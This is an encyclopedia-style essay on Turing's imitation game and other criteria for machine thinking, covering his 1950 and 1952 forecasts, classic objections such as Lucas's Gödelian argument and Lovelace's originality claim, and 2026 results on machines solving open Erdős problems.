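# Operational criteria for machine thinking and their use in forecasting AI

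## Turing's question and the imitation game

An operational criterion for machine thinking is a rule for deciding, from an observable result, whether a machine thinks. The best known is the Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to tell human from computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and gave a dated forecast for it. Other writers have since proposed different criteria. Some are met when machines can hold ordinary jobs or do most paid cognitive work (work done by thinking, reading, writing, calculating or deciding), and others when the growth of the whole economy changes. Anyone forecasting when machines will match people at cognitive work has to choose a criterion first, and the choice can move the date by decades.

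### What a criterion is for

People use such a rule as a definition, as evidence, or as a way to settle a bet, and much of the argument about Turing's test comes from confusing these uses. A driving test can serve all three. If the law defines a qualified driver as someone who has passed the test, then nobody who fails is a qualified driver, however well they handle a car. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can drive uses the test as evidence. He accepts a pass as good enough, but he knows that someone who grew up driving tractors may drive well without a licence. Two friends who bet on whether the applicant will pass by June need the test only to settle the bet. They have to agree on the date and on what counts as a pass, but they don't have to agree on whether passing makes anyone a good driver, because that doesn't affect who wins.

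A test that defines thinking must be passed by everything that thinks and by nothing else, in every imaginable case. If a test is used only as evidence of thinking, whatever passes it must think, but only in cases that actually arise, and some things that think may fail it. A rule for settling a forecast, which forecasters call a resolution criterion, needs no connection with thinking, but its wording must be clear enough that two people who disagree about everything else would read the result the same way. An objection that defeats a test as a definition may therefore leave it usable as evidence or for settling a bet.

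Readers of Turing have disagreed about which use he intended. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, took the test to be a definition of thinking and saw its being "operational" as an advantage. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, found no support for this in the text. Turing wrote of a "criterion" for thinking. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a radio discussion two years after the paper in which Turing said he did not want to give a definition and did not see why anyone needed to agree on one. Copeland and Proudfoot have the stronger case. Turing used the game as evidence of thinking and, in the same paper, to specify what his forecast meant.

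### Why Turing dropped the question

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. He thought it dangerous to start by defining "machine" and "think" according to ordinary usage. If usage fixes what the words mean, then the way to find both their meaning and the answer to the question is to survey the public, as in a Gallup poll. He called that absurd and offered no further argument.

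Even if usage settles what "think" means, it may not settle whether machines can think. A survey of how people use the word "poisonous" would tell a lexicographer what it means, but not whether a given mushroom is poisonous. Thinking is a harder case, because in 1950 people had used the word only of humans and perhaps some animals, and that usage didn't settle whether it applied to a machine that answered questions. A poll about such a machine would have collected guesses, so Turing had good reason to look for a question that an experiment could answer. He promised a replacement "closely related" to the original question. He later called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted that he could not drop it altogether, since people would disagree about whether the substitute was a fair one.

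### How the game works

Turing first describes the imitation game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter link between two rooms, so that C can't identify the players by voice. C questions both players and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help C. In Turing's example, X is the man, and when C asks about the length of his hair, he replies that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can protest that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can type the same protest.

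A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman, and he proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?"

Typing also draws the line that Turing wanted between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players, whom he also called witnesses, may boast of their charms or their strength as much as they like. The interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. Within those limits any subject is open, and Turing gave some specimens of what he had in mind:

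- The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness begs off because it never could write poetry.
- The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the witness gives 105,621.
- The interrogator describes a chess position in which the witness has a king and a rook against a bare king. After fifteen seconds the witness finds the rook move that gives checkmate.

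The chess answer in Turing's sample dialogue is correct, but the sum should be 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but it fits his later remark in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would expose it. He assumed throughout that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. He allowed that a better strategy might exist, but he thought it unlikely to matter much and chose not to discuss the theory of the game.

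### Why only digital computers may play

Turing still had to define "machine." He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental methods that produced machines their builders could not explain. He also wanted to exclude human beings born in the usual way. These conditions conflicted because biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and Turing did not want to count that as constructing a thinking machine. He therefore dropped the first condition and allowed only digital computers.

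When Turing wrote, "computer" was still a word for a person who calculated by following a book of rules, with no authority to depart from it. A digital computer does the same work with three parts. The store replaces the human computer's paper and rule book. The executive unit carries out individual operations, such as addition. The control ensures that the machine follows its instructions correctly and in order. One instruction might tell the machine to add the numbers in two places in the store. Another might tell it to jump to a different instruction if a certain place holds a zero, which lets the machine repeat steps until a condition is met.

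The restriction to such machines looks severe. Turing's case that it costs almost nothing rests on a property he called universality, and his own small example makes it plain. He imagined a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second, so that it has three positions, q1, q2 and q3. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A table of three rows describes the wheel completely:

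| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp now |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

A digital computer can hold this table in its store. Each second it reads the present position and the state of the lever, looks up the row, sets the lamp and moves to the next position. Somebody who sees only the lamp cannot tell whether a wheel or a computer is working it. The same procedure works for any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states, which Turing called a discrete-state machine. Digital computers are "universal" in the sense that the same computer, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any such machine when given a new programme for it. All digital computers are therefore in a sense equivalent, and if any discrete-state machine could do well in the game, a digital computer with the right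 programme could too.

Universality does not show that any digital computer could do well in the game. It also does not cover the brain, because the nervous system does not move between discrete states, and one of the nine objections Turing answered starts from this point. But universality let him ask more precisely whether one particular digital computer, given adequate storage, suitable speed and an appropriate programme, could play A's part satisfactorily. When an imaginary critic asked why he did not simply run the experiment with the computers of 1950, Turing replied that he was asking whether any imaginable computer could do well, not whether existing ones could.

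The forecast also depends on storage capacity, which Turing introduced in this part of the paper as a measure of a machine's size. It is the logarithm to base two of the number of states the machine can be in, expressed in binary digits. The wheel has three states, so its capacity is about 1.6. The computer at Manchester, on which Turing worked, had a capacity of about 165,000.

### Two points the rules leave open

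In the opening section, Turing replaced the man with a machine and changed nothing else. On a literal reading, B is still a woman, and the machine, like the man before it, has to pretend to be one. Several commentators, including the philosophers Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger, have read the test this way. One advantage of this reading is that the man and the machine attempt the same task, pretending to be something neither of them is, so their results can be compared directly.

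The rest of the evidence goes against the reading that the machine must imitate a woman. A few pages later Turing gave B's part to a man. Copeland adds that Turing wrote in a 1951 radio talk of a machine that could imitate a brain, with no mention of sex, and in 1952 described the machine as pretending to be a man. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered him writing the paper quickly and reading parts of it aloud with a giggle, and thought he meant it more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy. An author writing in that mood could easily have been careless about who plays which part. Copeland concludes that the machine has to imitate a human being, and most people who have run the test have interpreted it that way.

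The other open point, what counts as success, has caused more trouble. Under the question Turing substituted for "Can machines think?", the machine succeeds if interrogators make wrong identifications at least as often when it plays as when a man imitates a woman. Copeland rejects the view of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges that the man-woman game is a red herring, because that game sets the error rate the machine has to reach. Yet many readers have taken the standard for success from a different passage, where Turing forecast that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right.

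A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that men posing as women fool interrogators in 45 per cent of games. A machine that fools them in 35 per cent exceeds the figure in the forecast but does worse than the men. If the men succeed in only 20 per cent, a machine that succeeds in 25 per cent does better than they do but falls short of the forecast figure.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, side with Copeland. They ran man-woman games to obtain a benchmark, and they object that Turing's instructions don't give 70 per cent, or the 50 per cent that other experimenters have used, as a pass mark. They are right about the text, since Turing compares error rates where he states the new question and gives the 70 per cent figure where he states his beliefs about the future. The five minutes are also part of the forecast, and the game itself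 has no time limit. A drawback of the man-woman benchmark is that it depends on how well the men of a particular time and place can pose as women to the interrogators of that time and place, so the same machine could pass in one town and fail in the next.

### A machine could think and still fail

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could fail the imitation game because its conversation was strange, even though it could think. A man who tried to pass for a computer would likewise do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if somebody does build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

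With that reply Turing conceded that a thinking machine could fail the game. Success is therefore at most a sufficient condition of thinking, and a definition would need a condition that is also necessary. Copeland compares success in the game to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A review of *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a pair of conference collections from 1996, adds that an intelligent alien might do its best to pass as human and fail because of how it talks. The reviewers accept that this bias towards humans makes the game a poor benchmark for engineers, but answer that Turing never offered it as one.

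The concession makes a failure less informative than a pass. If the test is sufficient, a pass shows that the machine thinks, while a failure shows only that it did not pass for human. On the same assumption, a correct forecast of the first pass would give only the latest date by which machines think, since they might have begun years earlier in some way that no interrogator would mistake for a person's. Most of the later criticism of the test is about whether a pass is sufficient at all.

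### The versions of 1948 and 1952

Turing had already described a narrower version, based on chess, in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. A rather poor player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room and has to judge whether the opponent is another poor player or a "paper machine", Turing's term for a person working by hand through written rules for choosing moves. The players had to be weak because a strong one would soon see through the simple rules that a person could work by hand in 1948. Temtsin and colleagues count this as the first form of the imitation game. Its scope is much more limited than that of the 1950 game, because the player sees only chess moves, while the later interrogator can ask about subjects as different as a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

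The 1952 version comes from a discussion on BBC radio. The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the typescript, *AMT/B/6*, lists the speakers as Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, and the transmission dates as 14 and 23 January. In this version, a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jurors question one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and judge many times. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jurors, though Turing did not specify a figure. He wanted jurors who were not experts about machines, and he let them say anything they liked. IEEE Spectrum reports that their remarks did not have to be questions, just as a barrister's remarks in court do not. The machine might use all sorts of tricks to seem more like a man. Turing suggested calling machines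 that passed "Grade A" machines, to leave open whether they thought.

Turing had also mentioned a two-player form in 1950. Replying to one of the objections, he remarked that examiners play the game without B whenever they hold an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

In the three-player game, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and has to pick which. Being suspicious of both doesn't help, because calling one the machine means calling the other human. If B, the human witness, is removed, the interrogator meets one witness at a time and can call every one of them a machine. An interrogator who does this will never be fooled but will misjudge every human. A result from the two-player game therefore reflects how suspicious the interrogators were as well as how good the machine was. In the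 three-player game, the win rate (the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human) has a fixed reference point of 50%, the rate expected if the interrogator learns nothing from the conversation.

### What Turing forecast in 1950

Turing's main forecast was that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 could be programmed to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

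Turing's 1950 forecast was for about fifty years later, or around 2000, and in the same passage he wrote of the end of the century. He expected the machine to be possible by then, so the forecast could be correct even if nobody had built one for sale or put one to use.

The storage figure, 10^9 binary digits, is about 125 megabytes, or roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. Turing based it on estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and guessed that only a very small part was used for the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play required more than 10^9, at any rate against a blind man. He noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10^9. A store of 10^7 was already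 practicable, so capacity had to grow a hundredfold. He thought that speed probably needed no improvement, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing's 70 per cent is the upper limit on the interrogator's success rate, so the machine has to win at least 30 per cent of the time. Some commentators have reversed this and reported that the machine must deceive people 70 per cent of the time. Since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, Turing expected interrogators in 2000 to still do clearly better than chance. The forecast is weaker still because it concerns an "average interrogator". As the review of *The Legacy of Alan Turing* observes, it could come true even if certain questions would expose the machine at once, as long as an average person would not think of them in five minutes.

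Two people betting on Turing's prediction would first have to agree on which population the average interrogator comes from, how many games to play, and whether the five minutes cover both witnesses together or each separately. Still, the prediction is far easier to judge than most statements about thinking machines made before or since. Turing intended it to be tested, and wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Experimenters have since done it in several forms, and the results remain in dispute.

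Turing also believed that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The imitation game can test his forecast about how well machines would play, but not this one. Testing it would require studying how educated people talk, most naturally through a survey. Turing had found it absurd to use a survey to answer whether machines can think, but a survey is the right way to find out about opinion. A machine could do well at the game while educated people still denied that it thought, or people could get used to saying that computers think long before any computer played well.

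### Sixty programmers or a child

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He thought that computers were already fast enough and that enough storage was within reach, so the main problem was programming. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years at his own rate of about a thousand digits of programme a day might finish the job, if none of their work was discarded.

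The multiplication holds up:

1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

With 250 working days a year, the total falls to 7.5 × 10^8 digits, still close to the 10^9 in the forecast. The match assumes, though Turing did not say so, that the digits he wrote each day were binary, like those in which he measured storage, and that the programme would fill almost the whole store. It also assumes 3,000 person-years of work with nothing discarded. Turing himself concluded, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable."

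Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then teaching it. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the child's brain was something like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If so, the mechanism would be fairly easy to program, and he assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, the alterations as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of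 a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. The designer builds the machine so that whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever it did shortly before a reward becomes more likely. Turing noted that a pupil taught only this way cannot take in more information than the number of signals it gets. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So he also wanted other channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He thought it wise to include a random element too, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. When many solutions exist, a random search may find one sooner than a systematic search that starts in a region without any.

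Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it, even when able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Learning would also help in the imitation game, because a machine does not perform what it has learnt with complete certainty and so would make human-looking mistakes without anyone having to program them.

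Turing had hardly any results to support this proposal. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His forecast thus rested on a reasoned guess about storage, a comparison of speeds that favoured the machine, and a way of producing the programme that nobody had yet made to work.

### "At least 100 years"

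Turing gave a much later date in the 1952 broadcast. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in a match against a man with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later.

Turing's remark was about the version with a jury, which he had just described, so it does not simply revise his 1950 forecast. No one in the broadcast mentioned the five minutes or 70 per cent of that forecast. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, goes further and calls it a modern myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. On her account, his forecast for 2000 was for a lesser achievement, and he expected a pass only much later. The dates are consistent on that reading, since a machine would deceive an average person in three short conversations out of ten by 2000, but it would take at least another half-century for one to withstand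 unlimited questioning.

The wording does not fully support this. The 1950 interrogator could also ask about anything, so "no questions barred" does not clearly distinguish the two versions. Newman spoke of standing "any chance", which sounds like a lower standard than winning three games in ten. The remaining difference is mostly in the length and severity of the questioning, which the 1952 script does not specify.

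Turing may also have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 reported that he did not seem keen to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper, and suspected that a bad reception had made him "excessively cautious". Turing probably did not misspeak when he said a hundred years, since the four men read from prepared scripts and he had revised his part more than the others had.

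## Objections that a machine could never do well in the game

Turing could have been wrong about the date in his forecast, or about whether any machine would ever play the imitation game well. Of the nine objections he answered in 1950, six imply that an interrogator can always find some way to expose the machine, however much storage it has and whoever writes its programme. If even one of those six is sound, no date for the forecast could be right. The other three, including the argument from consciousness, imply nothing about how well a machine would play.

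### The mathematical objection

In the 1930s logicians proved limits on what certain machines can do. Turing had proved one of these results himself, and in 1950 he preferred it to Kurt Gödel's more famous theorem because it refers directly to machines. It shows that any digital computer with unlimited storage that answers questions with "yes" or "no" will answer some questions wrongly or not at all.

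The proof constructs such a question. Suppose the computer, M, takes questions about other machines, each identified by a written description. An engineer builds a second machine, D, that contains M. When D is given the description of some machine X, it asks M whether X will answer "yes" when given X's own description. D then gives the opposite answer to M's, and if M never answers, neither does D. The critical question for M is whether D will answer "yes" when given D's own description.

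| M's answer about D | What D then does | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Answers "no" | M is wrong |
| "No" | Answers "yes" | M is wrong |
| None | Never answers | M has missed the correct answer, "no" |

The engineer can add the right answer about D to M's programme, but that produces a new machine, and the same construction yields a question that the new machine can't answer correctly. Logicians call this method diagonalization. It can be shown with a grid that has a row for every machine, a column for every description, and in each square the machine's answer to that description. The diagonal contains each machine's answer to its own description, and D gives the opposite of each of these answers. If M were always right, D would differ from every machine in the grid, including itself, which is impossible.

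This limitation is an objection only if the human intellect does not share it. An interrogator could then unmask any machine by asking the question it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limitation. He granted that catching a machine in an error gives a feeling of superiority, but he gave the feeling little weight, because people often give wrong answers themselves and another machine may be cleverer than the one caught.

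The objection also has a practical weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the critical question requires detailed knowledge of the machine's internal programming, which the interrogator in the game does not have. The question would also be very long, because it has to describe the machine. Turing's forecast was about a machine with a store of 10^9 binary digits. If the description were that long, a teleprinter sending 50 digits a second would take about 230 days to transmit it, and the forecast allows five minutes. The human witness could answer no better, so the question would not distinguish the human from the machine.

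### Lucas, Penrose and the assumption of consistency

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas was less interested in the game than in whether a mind could be a machine at all. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from Gödel's theorem as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. One can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that system.
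2. If the system is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a formula which says, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system."
3. If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system of this kind does not prove it. So the formula is unprovable, which is just what it says, and therefore it is true.
4. The machine cannot produce the formula as true, but a person who follows the reasoning can see that it is. So the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

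Lucas thought Turing's reply missed the point. Lucas was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and even one trivial difference is enough to show that they are not. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds the formula that defeats it. The mechanist may add that formula as a new axiom, or add a device that keeps generating such formulae, but each change produces a definite new system to which Gödel's method also applies.

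The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if mathematicians settled questions by a procedure they knew was never wrong, they could put that procedure in M's place, build the corresponding D, and so come to know something the procedure cannot deliver. He concluded that mathematicians do not work by any procedure they can know to be sound. He also conjectured that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can imitate.

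Both versions depend on knowing that the system is consistent, because Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, the formula is true. Similarly, a person can conclude that M will stay silent about D, and that the correct answer is "no", only if they are certain that M never gives a wrong answer. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether M will stay silent or make a mistake. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are machines, they may be unable to prove theirs.

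Lucas spent much of his paper on this difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people reject a contradiction when they notice one, so their inconsistencies are only mistakes. He also held that a mind may conclude by informal argument that it is consistent, since Gödel ruled out only a formal proof inside the system.

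This defence shows that people try to be consistent, but the argument requires a person to know that the particular system supposedly describing their own reasoning is consistent. Such a description would be far too long and strange for anyone to check by inspection. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent, even though the mathematicians who relied on it had felt sure of it. Penrose's conclusion also leaves open the possibility that people reason by a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, or even which procedure it is.

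The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, an early critic, complained in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) of "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

Turing had offered a reply in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible. A player in the imitation game need not make that claim. The computer scientist William Rapaport observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no objection of this type has won the general acceptance that logicians give to Turing's own theorem.

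Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not give a forecaster reason to expect failure in the game. He allowed that people might one day build something so complex that it was no longer predictable and had a mind of its own, but he would not call it a machine in his sense of the word. If an interrogator could not tell this artefact from a person, it would still fulfil Turing's forecast.

### Lists of things no machine will do

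Other objectors accept everything that machines have done so far but claim that no machine will ever do some particular thing, X. Turing collected many examples of X. Critics said that a machine would never be kind or friendly, find a joke funny, love anyone or enjoy strawberries and cream. They also said that it would never show initiative, make a mistake, learn from experience, think about itself, match the variety of a man's behaviour or do anything really new.

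People usually gave no reasons for these claims, so Turing guessed at one. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this to an English child deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The machines people had seen were also unrepresentative because most had very little storage. Turing thought the complaint that machines lacked variety of behaviour was really about storage, and a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote.

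One objection Turing considered separately was that machines cannot make mistakes. He replied that this confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a part fails and the machine departs from its design. Philosophers usually discuss idealised machines, which by definition never break down and so cannot make such errors. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs a false statement. A machine can do this with every part working, as when it types "0 = 1" or when a weather program predicts rain for a day that turns out dry. Turing expected any machine that generalised from experience to draw some false conclusions, as people do.

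Turing considered whether a machine can be the subject of its own thought. If a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, he argued, its users would naturally call the equation its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine could be its own subject matter when it helps to write its own programmes or predicts the effect of changing its own structure. He expected machines to do this in the near future.

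Turing gave a more grudging answer to the objection that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that a machine might be made to enjoy them but that trying would be idiotic. He did see that the lack could matter indirectly, because people become friends partly by liking the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why an intelligent creature from another part of the universe should have to enjoy what people enjoy. That is a good reply if the question is whether a machine could think, but it doesn't help a machine that has to pass for a human.

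In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a machine that had not lived in the world as people do would give itself away. He proposed asking both witnesses to rate, for instance, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. People can answer at once, although no one has taught them the answer, because the sound of the word calls up associations gathered over a lifetime. The interrogator would collect ratings from a sample of people beforehand and see which witness came closer to them.

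French's premise was that such associations can come only from living a human life. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney replied with a program that took them from text. It queried a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to see which words occurred together, and Turney reported that it could answer a sample of French's questions appropriately. A small sample doesn't show that a machine could keep answering a long series of such questions, but it does rebut the argument that a machine without a body has no source for the answers.

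Turing suspected that many claims that a machine could never do X were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. When someone described a method by which a machine could do X, critics were seldom impressed. They thought any method a machine could use was too crude to count, so their objection was no longer a prediction about what the machine would do.

### Lady Lovelace and originality

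Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing took the quotation from the physicist Douglas Hartree, who thought her remark left open whether someone could build electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, although the machines of the time did not seem able to do this.

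Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but argued that it may have been able to in principle. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any discrete-state machine that had this ability. Turing also pointed out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". She wrote that the Engine could do what people knew how to order it to do, and later readers added the claim that it could do nothing else.

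One variant of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work did not simply grow out of what he had been taught or follow from well-known general principles. Another variant is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He expected critics to reply that the surprise comes from a creative act by the observer and does the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book requires just as much of a creative act.

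His better point is that people who think machines cannot surprise anyone tend to assume that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, a programmer who knew the programme would know all its results, and working out consequences would have no value. This assumption is false of people, who can know the rules of chess without knowing how a game will end.

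Turing later returned to the objection and compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, an idea produces on average less than one further idea, so the train of thought dies out. In a few, one idea leads to a whole theory, as a neutron sets off a growing reaction in a pile above the critical size. Turing asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in this way, and admitted that the comparison was not an argument that one could.

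Half a century later, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they complained that the Turing test rewards programmers for trickery, and proposed asking instead whether the designer can account for what the machine produces. Riedl (2014) gives their conditions in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*. A machine passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

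Riedl reports the criticism that nothing could pass the test. Anyone able to build the machine could, given enough time, trace how it produced its output, and for a learning system could work out what data had led to it. A looser reading of "explain" makes the test too easy. Engineers who train a large neural network know the training procedure and can inspect every number in the trained network, but they often cannot say why it produced one sentence and not another. If that counts as a failure to explain, the network passes even with a dull sentence. On either reading, the result depends much more on what the designer understands than on how original the output is.

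Riedl's own version gives the machine's designer no role. A human evaluator names a type of work and any number of constraints, for example a love story with an alien abduction, a heroine who saves the world and a talking cat. A referee rules out demands that are unrealistic for an average person, and the machine has to meet the rest as well as an amateur would. The evaluator adds one constraint at a time until the machine fails, and the machine's score is an average over many evaluators. The scores allow comparisons between machines, but Riedl set no threshold for counting a machine as intelligent, so a forecaster would have to supply one.

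### New mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics test more directly whether machines can do anything new, because a machine cannot repeat a solution that nobody has found. But it takes some care to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had in fact found solutions already in the literature.

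The test in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They had no internet access and got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

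*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports the first results, which cover five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one by finding a counterexample and one by a proof, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and its total rose to five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. Part of the difficulty is that Lean may lack earlier theorems that a written proof can cite. One OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

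In October OpenAI published far more results with much less checking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed results on roughly 9 per cent. It claimed a full solution for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. Most were general proofs, and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases.

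Verification was incomplete when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. They put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and nobody had yet done so. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Some of the rest may be hard for anyone to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

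By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The list includes solutions from any human or machine, so the total is not a score for any one model, but Epoch AI attributes many of the solutions to OpenAI's release.

A sceptic who sets aside the October release still has to account for the five problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI. The organisers fixed the formal statements in advance, an independent program checked the proofs, and there was no known solution for the model to copy. If "new" means a result that no person had, machines have done something new. A defender of Lovelace can still argue that people chose the problems, since neither the Erdős test nor the October release shows whether a machine can find a question worth asking. The argument that the models learned their methods from human mathematicians is weaker, because human mathematicians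 also learn their methods from others, as Turing's remark about the seed implies.

The imitation game requires much less than this. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, as many people would.

### The continuous nervous system

Unlike the nervous system, a digital computer moves between separate states. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. One might therefore conclude that a digital computer cannot imitate the nervous system's behaviour.

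Turing accepted the difference and denied that an interrogator could make use of it. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a given analyser would type when asked for the value of pi, because small physical disturbances affect the answer. It could still give the right sort of answer by choosing at random with suitable probabilities:

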